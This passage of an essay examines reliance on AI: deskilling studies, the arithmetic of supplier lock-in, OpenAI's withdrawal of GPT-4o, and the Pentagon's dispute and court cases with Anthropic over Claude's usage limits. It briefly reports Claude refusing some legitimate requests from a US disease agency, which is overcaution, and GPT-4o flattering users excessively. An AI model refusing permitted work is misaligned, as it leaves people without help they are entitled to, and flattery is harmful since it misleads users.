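Some of these problems long predate chatbots. In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people without an automated aid noticed 97% of certain events, while people with an aid that failed to report those events noticed only 59%. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots who normally flew with automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read instruments and fly by hand, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position. Those who kept thinking about the flight while the automation was on tended to retain these mental skills better. The programmers who asked the AI only about concepts may have benefited in the same way.

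Unlike an autopilot, a chatbot can explain its answers and say that it enjoys the user's company. Chatbots can therefore teach people in a way that most older tools could not, and people can become attached to them as they might to a friend. They can also do far more kinds of work. Someone who relies on satellite navigation may lose their sense of direction but still has to write their own letters, whereas a student can give one chatbot the reading, the essay and the maths homework.

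### When giving up a skill is harmless

People have given up many skills without much harm. Most drivers can't start a car with a crank, and they don't need to. Losing a skill matters more if the machine may be unavailable, or if people need the skill to notice the machine's mistakes or to learn something else.

The colonoscopy figures can illustrate the first of these. Suppose the Polish fall of 6 percentage points was entirely due to AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If a clinic has AI on for a share *p* of its examinations, it finds adenomas in at least as many patients as before when

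8.1*p* ≥ 6(1 − *p*), which means that *p* ≥ 0.43.

On these figures, a clinic that uses AI for half its examinations does slightly better than it would with no AI, while one that uses it for a third does worse. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in the earlier trials had also become worse at working without AI, which would have exaggerated the AI's benefit. If their unaided rate had already fallen by 6 points, the real gain would be only 2.1 points, and the clinic would need to use AI for at least 74% of examinations to avoid doing worse than with no AI. A clinic with reliable equipment might still accept that, provided its doctors could recognise the AI's mistakes.

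Recognising mistakes often takes different skills from doing the work. Shen and Tamkin expect that as AI improves, remembering the exact syntax of code will matter less, but reading code and finding errors will remain important for checking what the AI writes. It is not always clear which skills will remain important. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a study of programmers, suggests that they break problems into smaller parts themselves less often when they use AI. Nobody yet knows whether a person needs that skill to direct an AI well.

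The kitchenware shopkeeper could safely forget how to fill in a wholesaler's order form, because anyone could relearn that in an afternoon. Forgetting how many kettles the shop sells in a month is more serious, since the shopkeeper might then approve an order for 400. Coeckelbergh's prediction that people who only supervise machines become vulnerable fits the second case much better than the first. The shopkeeper could reduce the risk by estimating each month's order before looking at the agent's. This would take a few minutes and keep most of the agent's convenience.

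## What happens when a supplier or a government changes the terms

A shopkeeper who still estimates each month's order will notice when the agent gets it wrong, but that habit won't help if the agent changes overnight or stops working. Most people and businesses that use AI rent it, and when the rental ends they keep only the work it has already done.

### What two providers promise

In August 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms let the company update its services. OpenAI promised 30 days' notice before raising a subscription price or changing the terms in a way that seriously disadvantaged users. If it discontinued a service, it would give notice and refund unused prepaid fees. It could suspend anyone who broke its rules or whose use might cause harm, although users could appeal. Users owned the text ChatGPT wrote for them, but the terms did not entitle subscribers to any particular model, so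 OpenAI could replace the model inside ChatGPT and treat this as an update.

Developers who build products on a model get firmer promises. In late 2025, Anthropic's documentation said it would give them at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI publishes retirement dates and sells dated versions of its models so that an update does not unexpectedly change how a product behaves. In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring back a retired model, but it did not promise to let customers use it.

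### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had built their work around the old models, for example using one for creative writing and another for analysis. Others missed GPT-4o as they would a friend, and one of them, in a public question session on Reddit, described GPT-5 as "wearing the skin of my dead friend". GPT-5 was better at most tasks, but this was little comfort to people who had become attached to GPT-4o's manner. People in trials of relationship-seeking chatbots also became attached.

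Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within about a day to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He said that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for work had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer.

In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had made the personalities of newer models more adjustable based on what GPT-4o's users liked. The percentage is a poor measure of demand, since people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

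OpenAI may have had good reasons to withdraw GPT-4o. Old models take up chips that could run newer ones, and in April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. But the protests got subscribers only six more months of access, and no right to the model. OpenAI gave about two weeks' final notice, half of what its 2025 terms had promised for a price rise. Even when OpenAI gave users what they asked for, they were still subject to its power in Pettit's sense.

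### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each demanded

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is a far more powerful customer than a ChatGPT subscriber. It had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

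On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the Department would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, although Anthropic was still willing to supply it.

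The military could not stop using Claude so quickly, and both announcements allowed up to six months for the change. In March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Scientific American explained that staff must remove Claude from each system separately and that any replacement needs security approval before handling classified work.

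### The buyer's case and the maker's case

The Department argues that a military must be able to rely on its equipment for any lawful use. Suppliers, unlike elected officials, don't answer to voters for military decisions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic had suggested in a meeting that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a company to respond. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly points to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

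Anthropic argues that a maker knows how its product fails. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, so requiring only that uses be lawful was too weak a limit. An aircraft manufacturer that thought a plane unsafe in icy weather would have similar reasons to refuse to sell it for Arctic rescues, even if the flights were legal.

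These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. A buyer can insist on every lawful use, a maker can refuse, and the buyer can go elsewhere. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer likewise told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy the model. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The situation is harder when the buyer cannot leave quickly, or can punish the maker for refusing. Anthropic also depended on its customers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the company's evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

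### Why two courts reached different results

The Department had designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes, and different courts review designations under each. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The statute in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no real evidence of such a risk. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote that the Department was free to choose another supplier but not to impose such broad penalties.

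On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes its reasoning. The statute behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that the person need not have a bad motive. The majority said it did not dispute the California court's reading of the narrower statute. But it disagreed about the government's motive, finding that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its own restrictions.

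The courts also emphasised different kinds of control. In California, undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Department's systems. The restrictions existed only in the contract. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using AI "trapped in amber". Both points are correct, because the Department could have kept running the version it had but would have depended on Anthropic for every improvement.

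On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider…*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until a court overturns the September ruling, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems.

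### Renting a model, running published weights or training one's own

| Position | Who can switch it off | Who can alter it | Who can limit its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting access | The laboratory, its cloud host and any firm in between | The laboratory; the customer can change only its own instructions and software | The laboratory, through its terms, its filters and the model's training |
| Running published weights on one's own machines | The user | The user; the developer cannot change copies people have downloaded | The developer, through a licence that it may struggle to enforce |
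| Training one's own | The owner | The owner | The owner |

A government acting within the law can interfere with owning, contracting for and controlling an AI system. Anthropic trained its own model and holds the weights, yet the Department threatened to make it supply Claude on the government's terms.

A customer that rents an AI model can run into limits nobody designed for it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. A disease agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, but it needed Anthropic's help to fix the problem. If the agency had used a model with published weights, it could have retrained the model itself, provided it had the staff and chips.

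Published weights protect a user against sudden withdrawal, but the user may still fall behind because no developer has to release a better version. Training its own leading model frees an organisation from relying on another laboratory, but very few can afford it. The Department had a copy of Anthropic's model that the company could not switch off, but Anthropic kept its rights in the weights and limited by contract what the Department could do with them.

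### How the cost of moving gives a supplier power

Suppose a mail-order firm pays $20,000 a month for AI agents that handle orders and returns. A rival supplier offers an equally good service at the same price. Switching would cost $120,000, mostly for rewriting the agents' instructions, connecting them to the firm's systems and testing them. The firm expects to need the agents for another 24 months.

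If the current supplier raises its price by *r* dollars a month, moving saves the firm money when

24*r* > 120,000, which means that *r* > 5,000.

The supplier can therefore raise the price by up to 25% before the firm has a financial reason to leave. More generally, the largest monthly rise the firm will accept is the cost of moving divided by the number of months left, minus any monthly saving the rival already offers.

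| Situation | Largest monthly rise the firm will accept |
|---|---|
| The original example | $5,000 (25%) |
| The rival charges $2,000 a month less | $3,000 (15%) |
| The firm has built more of its business around the agents, so moving costs $360,000 | $15,000 (75%) |
| The firm has kept its records and instructions easy to transfer, so moving costs $24,000 | $1,000 (5%) |

A supplier may not be able to raise its price by 25%. It usually sets one price for many customers without knowing what each would pay to switch suppliers, and a rise that large would drive away those who could switch cheaply.

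A threat to withdraw the service gives the supplier more power than a price rise, because moving takes time. Suppose the firm needs four months to move but gets only 60 days' notice, and loses $50,000 for each month without agents. The two-month gap would add $100,000 to the $120,000 cost of moving. To avoid losing $220,000, the firm would accept a price rise of up to about $9,170 a month, or 46%. With four months' notice, the limit would fall back to 25%.

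The firm could also prepare a second supplier in advance. Suppose this costs $1,500 a month and cuts the cost of moving to $24,000. If the main supplier then raises its price as far as it can, the firm pays an extra $2,500 a month in total, including the cost of the preparation, instead of $5,000. If the price never rises, the firm has wasted $1,500 a month. With *p* as the chance that the supplier raises its price as far as it can, preparing is worthwhile when

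1,500 + 1,000*p* < 5,000*p*, which means that *p* > 0.375.

The Pentagon has decided that it needs more than one supplier. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael says it was a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of any dispute. By 10 September, just after the Department's own 180-day deadline for removing Claude, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Michael said that military users preferred the new models, but he had led the Department's side of the negotiations and so was not a neutral judge.
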